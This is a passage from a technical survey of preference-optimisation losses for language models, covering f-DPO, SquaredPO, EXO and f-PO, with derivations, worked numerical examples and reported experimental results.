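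Further from the start, the right-hand tail of the curve determines how the loss behaves. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses keep falling indefinitely, so each additional judgement in favour of an answer still raises its margin, but by less each time. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses go flat at 1, and the squared loss turns upwards, so all three keep the minimum finite even when annotators are unanimous. Tang and colleagues conclude that $\beta$ means something different for each loss and has to be tuned separately. In their summarisation experiments, the losses performed about equally well after this tuning.

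The quadratic penalty differs from the KL divergence for every choice of $\ell$. Let $\rho = m/\beta$ be the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If the answers in each pair are independent draws from $\mu$, then $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]$ is the variance of the log-ratio over answers from the data, whereas the KL divergence is its mean over answers from the policy.

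If the pairs came from the policy itself, a gradient step on the quadratic penalty $\tfrac12\rho^2$ would point in the same direction as a step on the KL divergence, but would be twice as long. (The formula of Tang and colleagues omits this factor of two.) The difference between the penalties is therefore that the quadratic one averages over the answers in the data, while the KL divergence averages over those the policy would now give.

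In the three-answer example, where one answer is missing from the data, two policies with very different KL divergences have the same quadratic penalty. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general point that DPO and IPO keep the ratio between two answers' probabilities close to its value under the reference model, but do not control the individual probabilities.

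The quadratic penalty and the KL divergence can also differ for reasons other than lack of coverage. Tang and colleagues construct a case in which the reference model is a mixture of three bell curves on a line, the policy is the same mixture shifted by a distance $c$, and the data come from a different mixture. Both penalties are zero at $c=0$, but the quadratic penalty has other local minima, some of them far from $c=0$, and gradient descent can stop in one while the KL divergence is still large. Near $c=0$ the two penalties rise and fall together. In the summarisation experiments, they also tracked each other while the policy stayed close to the reference model, and separated as it moved away.

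A larger $\beta$ therefore gives some control over the KL divergence, mostly by keeping the policy in the region where the two penalties agree. Averaging the penalty over the policy's own answers would require sampling them during training, which would make the loss intractable.

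## The view that the penalty for leaving the reference model should change

The losses in the GPO family differ in the curve $\ell$, but they all use the margin, which compares logarithms of probability ratios. Those logarithms come from the KL penalty in the objective. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) keeps DPO's logistic curve but changes the penalty, and so replaces the logarithm with another function of the ratio.

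Their main reason is that earlier work had found that RLHF makes a model's answers less varied. They suspect the KL penalty is the cause, because it penalises a policy only slightly for almost abandoning some of the reference model's answers. Their method, f-DPO, is as tractable as DPO and also has a recovery guarantee, but it recovers a different policy from DPO.

### From a penalty to a loss

Write $u(y) = \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. An f-divergence averages a function of this ratio over the reference model's answers:

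$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[f(u(y))\big].$$

The function $f$ is normally convex, with $f(1)=0$, so the divergence is zero when the two models agree. Choosing $f(u)=u\log u$ gives the usual KL penalty, and $f(u)=-\log u$ gives $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, with the two models swapped. The Jensen-Shannon penalty in f-DPO is the sum of the KL divergences from each model to the average of the two.

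The policy should now maximise expected reward minus $\beta D_f$, subject to two constraints: its probabilities must sum to one, and none may be negative. Wang and colleagues attach a multiplier $\lambda(x)$ to the sum and a multiplier $\alpha(y)\ge 0$ to each answer's probability. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to $\pi(y\mid x)$ is zero:

$$r(x,y) - \beta f'(u(y)) - \lambda(x) + \alpha(y) = 0.$$

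The multiplier $\alpha(y)$ can be positive only if the answer's probability is exactly zero. If the optimal policy gives every answer some probability, all the $\alpha(y)$ vanish, and

$$r(x,y) = \beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right) + \lambda(x).$$

Since $\lambda(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, just as $\beta\log Z(x)$ did in DPO. The f-DPO loss is therefore

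$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(u_w) - \beta f'(u_l)\big)\big],$$

where $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the ratios for the preferred and rejected answers. It needs the same four log-probabilities as DPO. For the KL penalty, $f'(u)=\log u+1$, and the formula reduces to DPO.

The cancellation is easy to miss if one assumes, by analogy with DPO, that the optimal policy is the reference model times some function of the reward, divided by a normalising factor $Z(x)$. This form is wrong for other penalties because the sum constraint shifts all the rewards by $\lambda(x)$, which is equivalent to rescaling the policy only when the policy depends exponentially on the reward. Wang and colleagues start from this form and find $Z(x)$ left inside $f'$, where it cancels only if $f'$ is a logarithm.

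### The slope near zero

The $\alpha(y)$ terms differ between answers and would not cancel, so the derivation works only for penalties that never push an answer's probability to zero. Wang and colleagues require $f'$ to be invertible and undefined at zero. For the penalties they use, $f'(u)$ falls to minus infinity as $u$ approaches zero. If an answer had zero probability, giving it a tiny amount would then reduce the penalty at an unlimited rate, and no finite difference in reward could outweigh that. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) describes such a penalty as a barrier that keeps all the probabilities positive.

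The chi-squared divergence, with $f(u)=\tfrac12(u-1)^2$, has no such barrier, because its slope $f'(u)=u-1$ is only −1 at zero. Suppose a prompt has two answers, equally likely under the reference model, with $\beta=1$ and a reward gap of 3. The formula would require $u_a-u_b=3$, and the ratios must add up to 2, so the better answer would need a probability of 1.25 and the worse one −0.25. The actual optimum gives them probabilities of 1 and 0. It is the same for every gap of 2 or more, so the probabilities no longer determine the gap.

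With more answers, the loss can also have the wrong minimum. For example, if three equally likely answers have rewards 2, 1 and −3, the policy that maximises reward minus the chi-squared penalty is (0.67, 0.33, 0). If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the loss built from $f'(u)=u-1$ is lowest at about (0.63, 0.37, 0). The third answer's probability cannot fall below zero, so minimising the loss distorts the balance between the other two to better fit the comparisons with the third.

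Total variation, with $f(u)=\tfrac12|u-1|$, also fails. In the two-answer case with $\beta=1$, the optimal policy keeps the even split for any gap below 1 and puts all the probability on the better answer for any gap above 1.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* adds the KL penalty to the chi-squared penalty, which restores the barrier. The resulting method, χPO, uses $f'(u)=u+\log u$. The paper includes the chi-squared part for the protection it gives when data are limited.

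### The policy that f-DPO recovers

For a single pair with true preference probability $p$, the average f-DPO loss is lowest when $\beta f'(u_a)-\beta f'(u_b)$ equals the log-odds of $p$, which is the reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model. If the comparisons link all the answers, they determine every $f'(u)$ up to a shared constant. For a strictly convex $f$, raising the constant raises every probability, so only one value makes them sum to one. The loss therefore has a single minimiser, the policy that maximises reward minus $\beta D_f$. This guarantee holds under the same conditions as DPO's.

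This target differs from the KL-regularised one. Suppose again that two answers are equally likely under the reference model, that $\beta=1$, and that the reward gap is now 1, so that people prefer the better answer 73% of the time. The KL target gives the better answer a probability of 0.73. With the Jensen-Shannon penalty, $f'(u)=\log\frac{2u}{1+u}$, and setting $u_a=2q$ and $u_b=2(1-q)$ gives

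$$\frac{q\,(3-2q)}{(1-q)(1+2q)} = e, \qquad q\approx 0.85.$$

Two developers who trained flexible models on the same unlimited data, one with DPO and one with Jensen-Shannon f-DPO, would therefore get different policies, and each would have a proof that their policy was optimal. The next table adds the swapped KL penalty and an α-divergence, which belongs to a family that runs between the two KL divergences.

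| Penalty | $f'(u)$ | Better answer, gap of 1 | Better answer, gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | $\log u+1$ | 0.73 | 0.993 |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\log\frac{2u}{1+u}$ | 0.85 | 0.998 |
| α-divergence, α = ½ | $2(1-u^{-1/2})$ | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi)$ | $-1/u$ | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Much of the difference between 0.73 and 0.85 comes from the scale of the penalty. Close to the reference model, the strength of a penalty depends on $f''(1)$, which is ½ for Jensen-Shannon and 1 for the others. Doubling $\beta$ for Jensen-Shannon corrects for this and gives 0.72 at a gap of 1, almost the same as KL.

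The penalties still differ for strong preferences. At a gap of 5, the worse answer keeps a probability of 0.7% under the KL penalty, about 3% under the rescaled Jensen-Shannon penalty and 9% under the swapped KL penalty. As the gap grows, this probability shrinks exponentially under KL but only in proportion to one over the gap under swapped KL. Because the shapes differ, no single change of $\beta$ turns one target into another. Wang and colleagues want the diversity that the slower decline preserves, but in their experiments the penalties that produced more varied answers also tended to have lower preference accuracy.

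f-DPO's guarantee is therefore worth having only if its target is the right one, which the proof cannot show. The KL penalty does not automatically give the right target either, since developers chose it too.

Changing the penalty also doesn't solve the problem of missing comparisons. In the earlier three-answer example, with reference probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), annotators compare $a$ with $b$ and never see $c$. The f-DPO loss is not a margin loss, so its minimisers differ from DPO's, but it still has infinitely many. With the Jensen-Shannon penalty, they include (0.72, 0.08, 0.20) and (0.08, 0.02, 0.90).

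The penalty can change independently of what the policy maximises. In *Generalizing Offline Alignment Theoretical Paradigm with Diverse Divergence Constraints*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2024) extend ΨPO to other divergences and obtain a version of IPO for each. They report that the Jensen-Shannon version outperformed IPO when they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

### Penalties that are not convex

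Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, determine which functions $f$ lead to the f-DPO loss. They call $f$ DPO-inducing if substituting any optimal policy of the penalised objective into the Bradley-Terry likelihood produces that loss. They show that $f$ is DPO-inducing exactly when every optimal policy gives every answer a positive probability, whatever the rewards, the reference model and $\beta$.

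For an $f$ that is continuous and has a continuous derivative above zero, their theorem has two cases. If $f(0)$ is infinite, $f$ is DPO-inducing, because a policy that dropped an answer would pay an infinite penalty. If $f(0)$ is finite, $f$ is DPO-inducing if and only if the ratio $(f(t)-f(0))/t$ has no lower bound as $t$ approaches zero. When $f'$ has a limit at zero, both cases reduce to one test:

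$$\lim_{t\to 0^+} f'(t) = -\infty.$$

To prove that the condition is necessary, Pipano and colleagues take a reference model that gives equal probability to each of $n$ answers. If the ratio does have a lower bound, they can give one answer a reward so high that the best policy puts all its probability on that answer. The other answers then have probability zero, so one can no longer work out their rewards from their probabilities.

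The test does not require convexity. For example, $f(t)=\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, whose derivative is $(\log t)/t$, passes but is not convex. It penalises the squared log-ratio averaged over the reference model's answers. Averaging over the policy's answers instead gives $f(t)=\tfrac12 t(\log t)^2$, which fails because its derivative rises to plus infinity near zero.

But being DPO-inducing is weaker than having a recovery guarantee. It means that every optimal policy satisfies the equation between reward gaps and differences in $f'$. Recovery also requires the converse, that every policy satisfying the equation is optimal. A strictly convex $f$ ensures this because $f'$ then takes each value only once. Without convexity, the equation can have several solutions, and the loss is equally low at all of them.

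### The condition against displacement

Pipano and colleagues also use the choice of $f$ to address likelihood displacement, the fall in probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer. Let $S_x$ be the set of answers to prompt $x$ in the dataset, and consider an objective that penalises only those answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\sum_{y\in S_x}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f(u(y)).$$

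An objective that penalises departure from the reference model only on the few answers in the dataset provably leads to the same f-DPO loss as one that penalises it on all answers. Under the restricted objective, a policy can move probability to answers outside the dataset without penalty.

How far the dataset's answers then fall depends on where $f$ has its minimum. Suppose that $f$ is lowest at a single point $c\le 1$, and that some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as every answer in it. Pipano and colleagues show that every optimal policy of the restricted objective satisfies

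$$\pi(y\mid x)\le c\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) \quad\text{for all } y\in S_x.$$

If an answer in the dataset had more probability than this, moving the excess to the best answer outside the dataset would lower the penalty without lowering the reward. The assumption about rewards is mild, since a dataset usually contains only two of the enormous number of possible answers to each prompt.

The function $t\log t$ is lowest at $1/e\approx 0.37$, so under the restricted objective both answers in a pair would lose at least 63% of their probability. The minimum of χPO's function is at about 0.57. Pipano and colleagues call $f$ displacement-resistant if its minimum is at 1 or above. They present this condition as necessary for preventing displacement and acknowledge that they have not shown it is sufficient. With a minimum at exactly 1, the bound still implies that no answer in the dataset gains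 probability, but it no longer requires the answers to lose any.

A more serious difficulty is that different functions can produce the same loss. Adding $a(t-1)$ to $f$, for any constant $a$, shifts $f'$ by a constant, which cancels in the loss. It doesn't change the full divergence either, since $u-1$ averages to zero over the reference model's answers. But it moves the minimum of $f$. For example, $t\log t-t+1$ defines the same KL divergence as $t\log t$ and gives the same DPO loss, yet its minimum is at 1. So DPO's loss can be derived from a function that is displacement-resistant and also from one that is not.

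The condition is necessary only for the restricted objective with a particular choice of $f$. It does not classify losses, so it cannot be a necessary condition for a loss to avoid displacement. Something else must explain any advantage a new loss has in training.

### SquaredPO

Pipano and colleagues build their method, SquaredPO, on $f(t)=\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which passes both tests. Its loss is

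$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{u_w}\log u_w - \frac{\beta}{u_l}\log u_l\right)\right].$$

This is DPO with each answer's $\beta$ divided by the ratio of its current probability to its reference probability. If training reduces a preferred answer to a tenth of its reference probability, its effective $\beta$ becomes ten times larger, and any further fall raises the loss more steeply. This is a reason to expect less displacement, and because it comes from the loss itself, it doesn't depend on where $f$ has its minimum.

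The same formula has a drawback for answers whose probability rises. The function $(\log u)/u$ increases until $u=e\approx 2.7$ and then decreases. Once a preferred answer is more than 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model, making it even more likely raises the loss. Any answer with a reference probability below 0.37 can reach this range, including nearly every long answer a language model could give.

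This is also where recovery can fail. Suppose the reference model gives the better of two answers a probability of 0.001, with $\beta=1$ and a reward gap of 0.2, which corresponds to a 55% preference. SquaredPO's average loss is then lowest when the better answer has a probability of about 0.0013, 0.014 or 0.133, but only 0.133 maximises the objective. If the answer's probability can vary freely, gradient descent with small steps from the reference model stops at 0.0013. So although SquaredPO is tractable, it lacks the recovery guarantee that f-DPO has with a strictly convex penalty.

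In *SquaredPO*, the slides for their conference presentation, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues compare SquaredPO with DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained the model on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts that each come with a preferred and a rejected summary, for up to four epochs, or passes through the data. They used LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the trained model's summaries to those of the reference model. After one epoch the methods were about level, at 51.8% for DPO and 50.8% for SquaredPO. DPO's win rate then fell to 45.0% after two epochs and 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's barely changed, at 50.6% and then 51.0%. The stated uncertainty on each figure is about one percentage point.

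Unlike SquaredPO, DPO therefore deteriorates badly with longer training. But SquaredPO's win rate never rises much above 50%, so on this task it remains stable while hardly improving on its starting point.

After one epoch, the three methods differed little on general benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, where an automatic judge compares answers with those of a strong baseline, the win rates adjusted for answer length were 29.2% for SquaredPO, 29.3% for χPO and 29.6% for DPO. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions marked out of 10, the three methods scored 7.92, 7.90 and 7.93.

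The effect on displacement was much larger. Preferred summaries still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. Pipano and colleagues also tracked the preferred summaries whose probability fell in the first epoch. Under DPO, 99.6% of them fell again in each of the next three epochs, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. With a much smaller model, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, and another dataset, UltraFeedback, the figures were 35.6% under DPO and 1.6% under SquaredPO.

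Pipano and colleagues state several limits of their work. They tested performance on only one model and one dataset, compared SquaredPO only with DPO and χPO, and used LoRA for all training. Their theory describes optimal policies, not the path that training takes. They also tried only one new function and did not tune SquaredPO's settings.

All the methods used $\beta=0.01$, which makes the comparison with DPO harder to interpret because this value restrains the policy far more in SquaredPO once the policy has moved away from the reference model. To fit an 80% preference at that value, DPO needs the two answers' log-ratios to differ by about 139. SquaredPO can fit it by lowering the rejected answer's log-ratio by about 3.6 without changing the preferred answer's. DPO with a larger $\beta$ might also have shown less displacement and deterioration, so a comparison at equal $\beta$ cannot separate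 the effect of the new penalty's shape from that of its strength.

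## The view that the policy should be matched to the target with a reward model

f-DPO changes the target by changing the penalty. Another approach keeps the usual target $\pi^*$ and changes how training measures the policy's distance from it. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, argue that DPO uses the KL divergence in the wrong direction, and propose a method called efficient exact optimisation (EXO) that uses the other one. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, extend the idea to any f-divergence. In their full forms, both methods aim at the usual target, but they need a reward model. Both also have a simplified version for preference pairs, and that version usually has a different minimum.

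### Two directions of the KL divergence

The derivation of DPO rewrote the RLHF objective as $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. This identity holds for every policy, and *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) also derives it. A policy therefore falls short of the best possible value by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$.

Swapping the two distributions gives a different quantity. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ is an average over the policy's own answers, so it is large when the policy gives answers that the target hardly ever gives. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$ is an average over the target's answers, so it is large when the policy misses some of them. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a model trained with the former can settle on one likely group of answers and ignore the others, while the latter pushes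 it to cover them all. Hence the names mode-seeking and mean-seeking KL. (Many papers call them "reverse" and "forward" KL, but Han and colleagues use those two words in the opposite sense to Ji and colleagues.)

Both divergences are zero only when the policy equals the target, so the two directions have the same minimiser if the policy can represent the target. If it can't, they can lead to very different policies. Suppose a user asks for a city and its country, and the target gives "Paris, France" 60% of the time, "Rome, Italy" 38%, and each of the two mismatched answers 1%. A policy that picks the city and the country independently can't learn this.

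| Policy | Paris, France | Rome, Italy | Mismatched | KL(policy‖target) | KL(target‖policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Best by mode-seeking KL | 0.96 | < 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 2.35 |
| Best by mean-seeking KL | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 1.19 | 0.57 |

The mean-seeking policy gets the overall frequency of each city and each country right, but gives a wrong answer almost half the time. The mode-seeking policy is nearly always right, but almost never mentions Rome. By the identity above, with $\beta=1$, the mode-seeking policy is also better under the RLHF objective, falling short of the optimum by 0.48, compared with 1.19 for the mean-seeking policy. The strongest argument for EXO is that anyone who accepts this objective has already accepted mode-seeking KL as the way to rank imperfect policies.

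Real language models do choose each word in the light of earlier ones, so they would have no trouble with this example. Ji and colleagues argue that they are limited in a subtler way. To give the first word its correct probability, a model has to weight it by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over every possible continuation, and it has to do so without seeing any of them. Ji and colleagues cite a proof by Lin and colleagues (2021), based on computational complexity, that word-by-word models cannot represent every distribution defined by a score on whole answers. The proof establishes that a gap can exist, but not how large it is for ordinary reward models. (Other results on limited policies come later.)

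Some researchers don't want the mode-seeking behaviour. Ji and colleagues say that diversity is worth having only if the extra answers are good, and that their objective keeps some diversity anyway because it rewards entropy. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), which is about training models to reason, says that mode-seeking KL makes policies converge on a single solution, and approximates mean-seeking KL over groups of samples instead. The terms "mode-seeking" and "mean-seeking" can also mislead. In the simulations of *Retaining by Doing* (2025), mean-seeking KL preserved more of a model's old behaviour when the starting policy had a single peak, but mode-seeking KL preserved more when it had two, which the paper describes as closer to practice.

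### How EXO uses several answers and a reward model

Computing mode-seeking KL directly would require samples from the changing policy, which is what makes RLHF laborious. Ji and colleagues rewrite it as an average over the reference model's answers, where $u$ is again the ratio of policy to reference model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[u(y)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right].$$

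Developers can therefore generate the answers once, before training starts. The target's probabilities still contain the intractable sum $Z(x)$, but this sum equals the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers drawn from the reference model, so developers can estimate it from a sample.

EXO draws $K$ answers to each prompt from the reference model, and a reward model gives each one a score $r_i$. The method then turns the policy's ratios and the rewards into two distributions over just those $K$ answers:

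$$P_i = \frac{u_i^{\beta_\pi}}{\sum_j u_j^{\beta_\pi}}, \qquad R_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\beta_r}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\beta_r}}, \qquad L_{\text{EXO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^K P_i\log\frac{P_i}{R_i}\right].$$

The two strengths multiply to $\beta$. DPO corresponds to $\beta_\pi=\beta$ and $\beta_r=1$, and ordinary RLHF to $\beta_\pi=1$ and $\beta_r=\beta$.

Ji and colleagues prove that, as $K$ grows without limit, the gradient of this loss points in the same direction as the gradient of the RLHF objective. This holds for any policy at any stage of training, whereas a recovery guarantee covers only the end point. However, the theorem applies to the ordinary objective only when $\beta_\pi=1$, and Ji and colleagues recommend $\beta_\pi=0.5$. For values other than 1, the objective contains a tempered policy, proportional to $\pi^{\beta_\pi}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\beta_\pi}$. The minimiser is the same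 if the policy is flexible, but a limited policy may end up at a different solution.

Their case against DPO uses the same construction. Replacing the sum with $-\sum_i R_i\log P_i$ gives a $K$-answer version of DPO, whose gradient approaches that of mean-seeking KL as $K$ grows. With two answers and the annotator's choice in place of $R$, this version becomes the usual DPO loss. The link between DPO and mean-seeking KL is therefore exact only for a version of DPO with a reward model and unlimited samples.

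In practice $K$ is small (Ji and colleagues use 4 and 8), and the answers come from the reference model. If the best answers have a combined probability of one in 10,000 under that model, fewer than one in 1,000 groups of eight will contain any of them.

EXO also depends heavily on the reward model. It needs a score for every sampled answer, and both the order of the scores and the differences between them have to be right. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a mode-seeking method especially needs a reward model that gives its highest scores to the best answers, and they still found cases where the policy exploited errors in the rewards. In the city example, if the reward model mistakenly scored "Rome, France" far above the rest, the mode-seeking policy would give that answer almost every time.

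### The f-PO objective

Han and colleagues put any f-divergence in place of the KL divergence. They leave the reward undivided and apply all of $\beta$ to the policy:

$$\hat\pi \propto \pi^{\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\beta}, \qquad \hat\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r}, \qquad D_f(\hat\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi^*}\left[f\!\left(\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

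Because $f$ is strictly convex around 1, the divergence is zero only if $\hat\pi=\hat\pi^*$. Then $\pi^\beta$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta}\,e^{r}$, and taking the $\beta$-th root gives the usual target, $\pi\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Unlike f-DPO, where $f$ measures the distance from the reference model, f-PO therefore has the same minimiser for every $f$, provided the policy is flexible enough.

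The normalising sums hidden in $\hat\pi$ and $\hat\pi^*$ are intractable again. Han and colleagues estimate them from $K$ answers, as EXO does, with $\beta_\pi=\beta$ and $\beta_r=1$:

$$L_{f\text{-PO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K} R_i\, f\!\left(\frac{P_i}{R_i}\right)\right].$$

Choosing $f(u)=u\log u$ gives EXO, and $f(u)=-\log u$ gives the $K$-answer version of DPO. Han and colleagues prove that this loss equals the f-divergence in the limit as $K$ goes to infinity. They call it unbiased because of this theorem, but for finite $K$ the loss divides by estimated sums, which generally introduces bias.

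### From groups of answers to labelled pairs

A typical preference dataset has two answers per prompt and no rewards. Han and colleagues adapt their loss to it in two steps.

They begin by setting $K=2$. The policy's distribution over a pair $(a,b)$ is then $\sigma(m)$ and $\sigma(-m)$. The rewards give $p=\sigma(r_a-r_b)$ and $1-p$, which are the Bradley-Terry preference probabilities. The loss on the pair is

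$$p\,f\!\left(\frac{\sigma(m)}{p}\right) + (1-p)\,f\!\left(\frac{\sigma(-m)}{1-p}\right).$$

The recovery guarantee still holds, although this expression is no longer the divergence between whole policies. It is an f-divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, so it is zero exactly when $\sigma(m)=p$. If the comparisons link all the answers and the policy is flexible, only the target makes the expression zero for every pair. Recovery therefore requires the true $p$ for each pair, which has to come from a reward model, but it does not require an unlimited number of samples.

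Next, Han and colleagues replace the reward probabilities with the annotator's label, softened slightly to avoid dividing by zero. The preferred answer gets $1-\varepsilon$ and the rejected one $\varepsilon$:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,f\!\left(\frac{\sigma(m)}{1-\varepsilon}\right) + \varepsilon\,f\!\left(\frac{\sigma(-m)}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

This loss is tractable, but for most functions $f$ it no longer recovers the target. For $f(u)=-\log u$, the loss with known $p$ is $-p\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$ plus a constant. It is linear in $p$, so averaging it over individual labels gives the same result as inserting the true probability, apart from a small error due to $\varepsilon$. For $f(u)=u\log u$, the logarithm applies to the label instead, and averaging over judgements puts the minimum at

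$$m = (2p-1)\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the value that both groups use for pairs, pairwise EXO's optimal margin is 4.14 at $p=0.8$, whereas the log-odds are 1.39. The factor $2p-1$ in this margin is the value that minimises the squared loss behind IPO, so for a single pair, pairwise EXO's optimum is IPO's multiplied by 6.9.

A further simplification lets $\varepsilon$ go to zero and keeps only the first term, which leaves the bare form $f(\sigma(m))$. Kim and colleagues list this as the simple version of f-PO and rate it as simple but not optimal, while they rate the full version as optimal but not simple. When $f(u)=-\log u$, the second term vanishes with $\varepsilon$, so the bare form is DPO. For faster-growing functions, the second term does not vanish. For example, the Jeffrey divergence, which is the sum of the two KL divergences, has $f(u)=(u-1)\log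 u$. At $\sigma(m)=0.8$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the first term is then 0.04 and the discarded second term is 1.05.

Minimising each version for a true preference of 80% gives these implied preferences, $\sigma(m)$:

| Function $f(u)$ | Divergence | Exact $p$ | Labels, ε = 0.001 | Bare form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log u$ | mean-seeking KL (DPO) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| $(u-1)\log u$ | Jeffrey | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
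| $u\log u-(u+1)\log\frac{1+u}{2}$ | Jensen-Shannon | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| $u\log u$ | mode-seeking KL (EXO) | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.41 |

The bare form of EXO's function would even favour the answer most people reject. Neither group proposes training with it, since pairwise EXO keeps both terms.

The divergence also does not determine the bare form. Adding a multiple of $u-1$ to $f$ changes the bare form but not the divergence or the two-term loss. For example, $-\log u$ and $-\log u+u-1$ define the same divergence, but the bare form of the second is minimised at half the log-odds, which implies a preference of 0.67 instead of 0.80.

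### The Jeffrey example in detail

Write $s$ for $\sigma(m)$. When $a$ wins, the bare Jeffrey loss is $-(1-s)\log s$, and when $b$ wins it is $-s\log(1-s)$. The average over many judgements is

$$-p\,(1-s)\log s-(1-p)\,s\log(1-s).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives

$$p\,\varphi(s) = (1-p)\,\varphi(1-s), \qquad \varphi(s)=\frac1s-1-\log s.$$

For $p=0.8$, the ratio $\varphi(1-s)/\varphi(s)$ must equal 4. At the correct value, $s=0.8$, it is $5.609/0.473\approx11.9$. Because $\varphi$ is decreasing, the ratio falls as $s$ falls, and the only solution is $s\approx0.686$, where it is $3.343/0.835\approx4.0$. A policy that minimises the loss perfectly therefore behaves as if 69% of people preferred $a$, with a margin of 0.78 instead of 1.39.

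This loss fails the ratio test for margin losses, so it lacks the recovery guarantee. But its best margin is nearly proportional to the log-odds, at between 0.55 and 0.57 times their value for any majority up to 99%. The minimiser is therefore close to the usual target for a $\beta$ about 1.8 times the stated one, and a developer could correct most of the error by choosing a smaller $\beta$. Pairwise EXO is harder to correct because its margin falls from 3.4 times the log-odds for narrow majorities to 1.5 times at 99%.

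### The reply that real policies never reach the minimum

Ji, Han and their colleagues argue against such calculations that real policies have limited capacity and training stops early, so no policy reaches the exact minimum. On this view, the shape of the divergence matters more than its minimiser, because the shape determines which imperfect policy training produces. Kim and colleagues, although they want a loss with the guarantee, agree that the form of the objective affects the result in practice.

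Han and colleagues add that the derivation of DPO assumes an optimal policy, which a model early in training is not. This part of the reply is weak, because DPO's change of variables works for any policy. A policy early in training corresponds to a poor estimate of the reward, and an untrained reward model gives a poor estimate too.

Limited capacity is a better reason, but the theorems that support it need many answers per prompt. The city example shows how much the result can change with only two. Suppose the reference model gives all four answers equal probability, $\beta=1$, and training uses pairs drawn from that model with exact preference probabilities. Trained with the mode-seeking loss, the limited policy gives "Paris, France" 31% of the time, "Rome, Italy" 20%, and a mismatched answer 49%. With DPO, the figures are 28%, 22% and 50%. With unlimited answers per group, the same mode-seeking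 loss gave 96% for Paris and 4% for mismatches. The loss on each pair compares the policy with the target on only those two answers. When the policy cannot fit all the pairs, minimising the sum of these pairwise divergences is a different compromise from minimising the divergence over all the answers.

The shape can still affect training on pairs because it changes the size of the gradients. At a margin of zero, where training starts, the gradient of pairwise EXO with respect to the margin is about 3.5 times DPO's. On a pair that the policy misranks by a margin of 5, it is 8% of DPO's, so EXO does little to correct such a pair. On unanimous pairs, EXO's loss has its minimum at a margin of 6.9, while DPO's has no minimum.

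Ji and colleagues report that pairwise EXO clearly outperformed DPO, and attribute this to mode-seeking KL. But their theorem does not cover the pairwise version, and they used the same $\beta$ for both methods. At the same $\beta$, EXO's best margin for an 80% preference is three times DPO's, so EXO also allows the policy to move much further from the reference model.

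## The view that matching probability ratios gives both simplicity and the guarantee

The full form of f-PO needs the true preference probability of every pair, and the simplified form, which doesn't, usually has the wrong minimum. Kim and colleagues argue that developers don't have to choose between simplicity and the guarantee. Their framework, Bregman preference optimisation (BPO), gives a family of losses that are all as tractable as DPO's and are minimised by the usual target policy. The claim is correct under the same conditions as DPO's guarantee. It is less surprising than it sounds, because every loss in the family is a margin loss that passes the ratio test.

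### Estimating a ratio from samples

BPO comes from density-ratio estimation, which measures how much more likely an outcome is under one distribution than under another. The task is to estimate the ratio $p_{\text{nu}}(x)/p_{\text{de}}(x)$ using samples from the numerator distribution $p_{\text{nu}}$ and the denominator distribution $p_{\text{de}}$. Estimating each distribution separately and then dividing works badly, because a small error in the denominator can cause a large error in the ratio.

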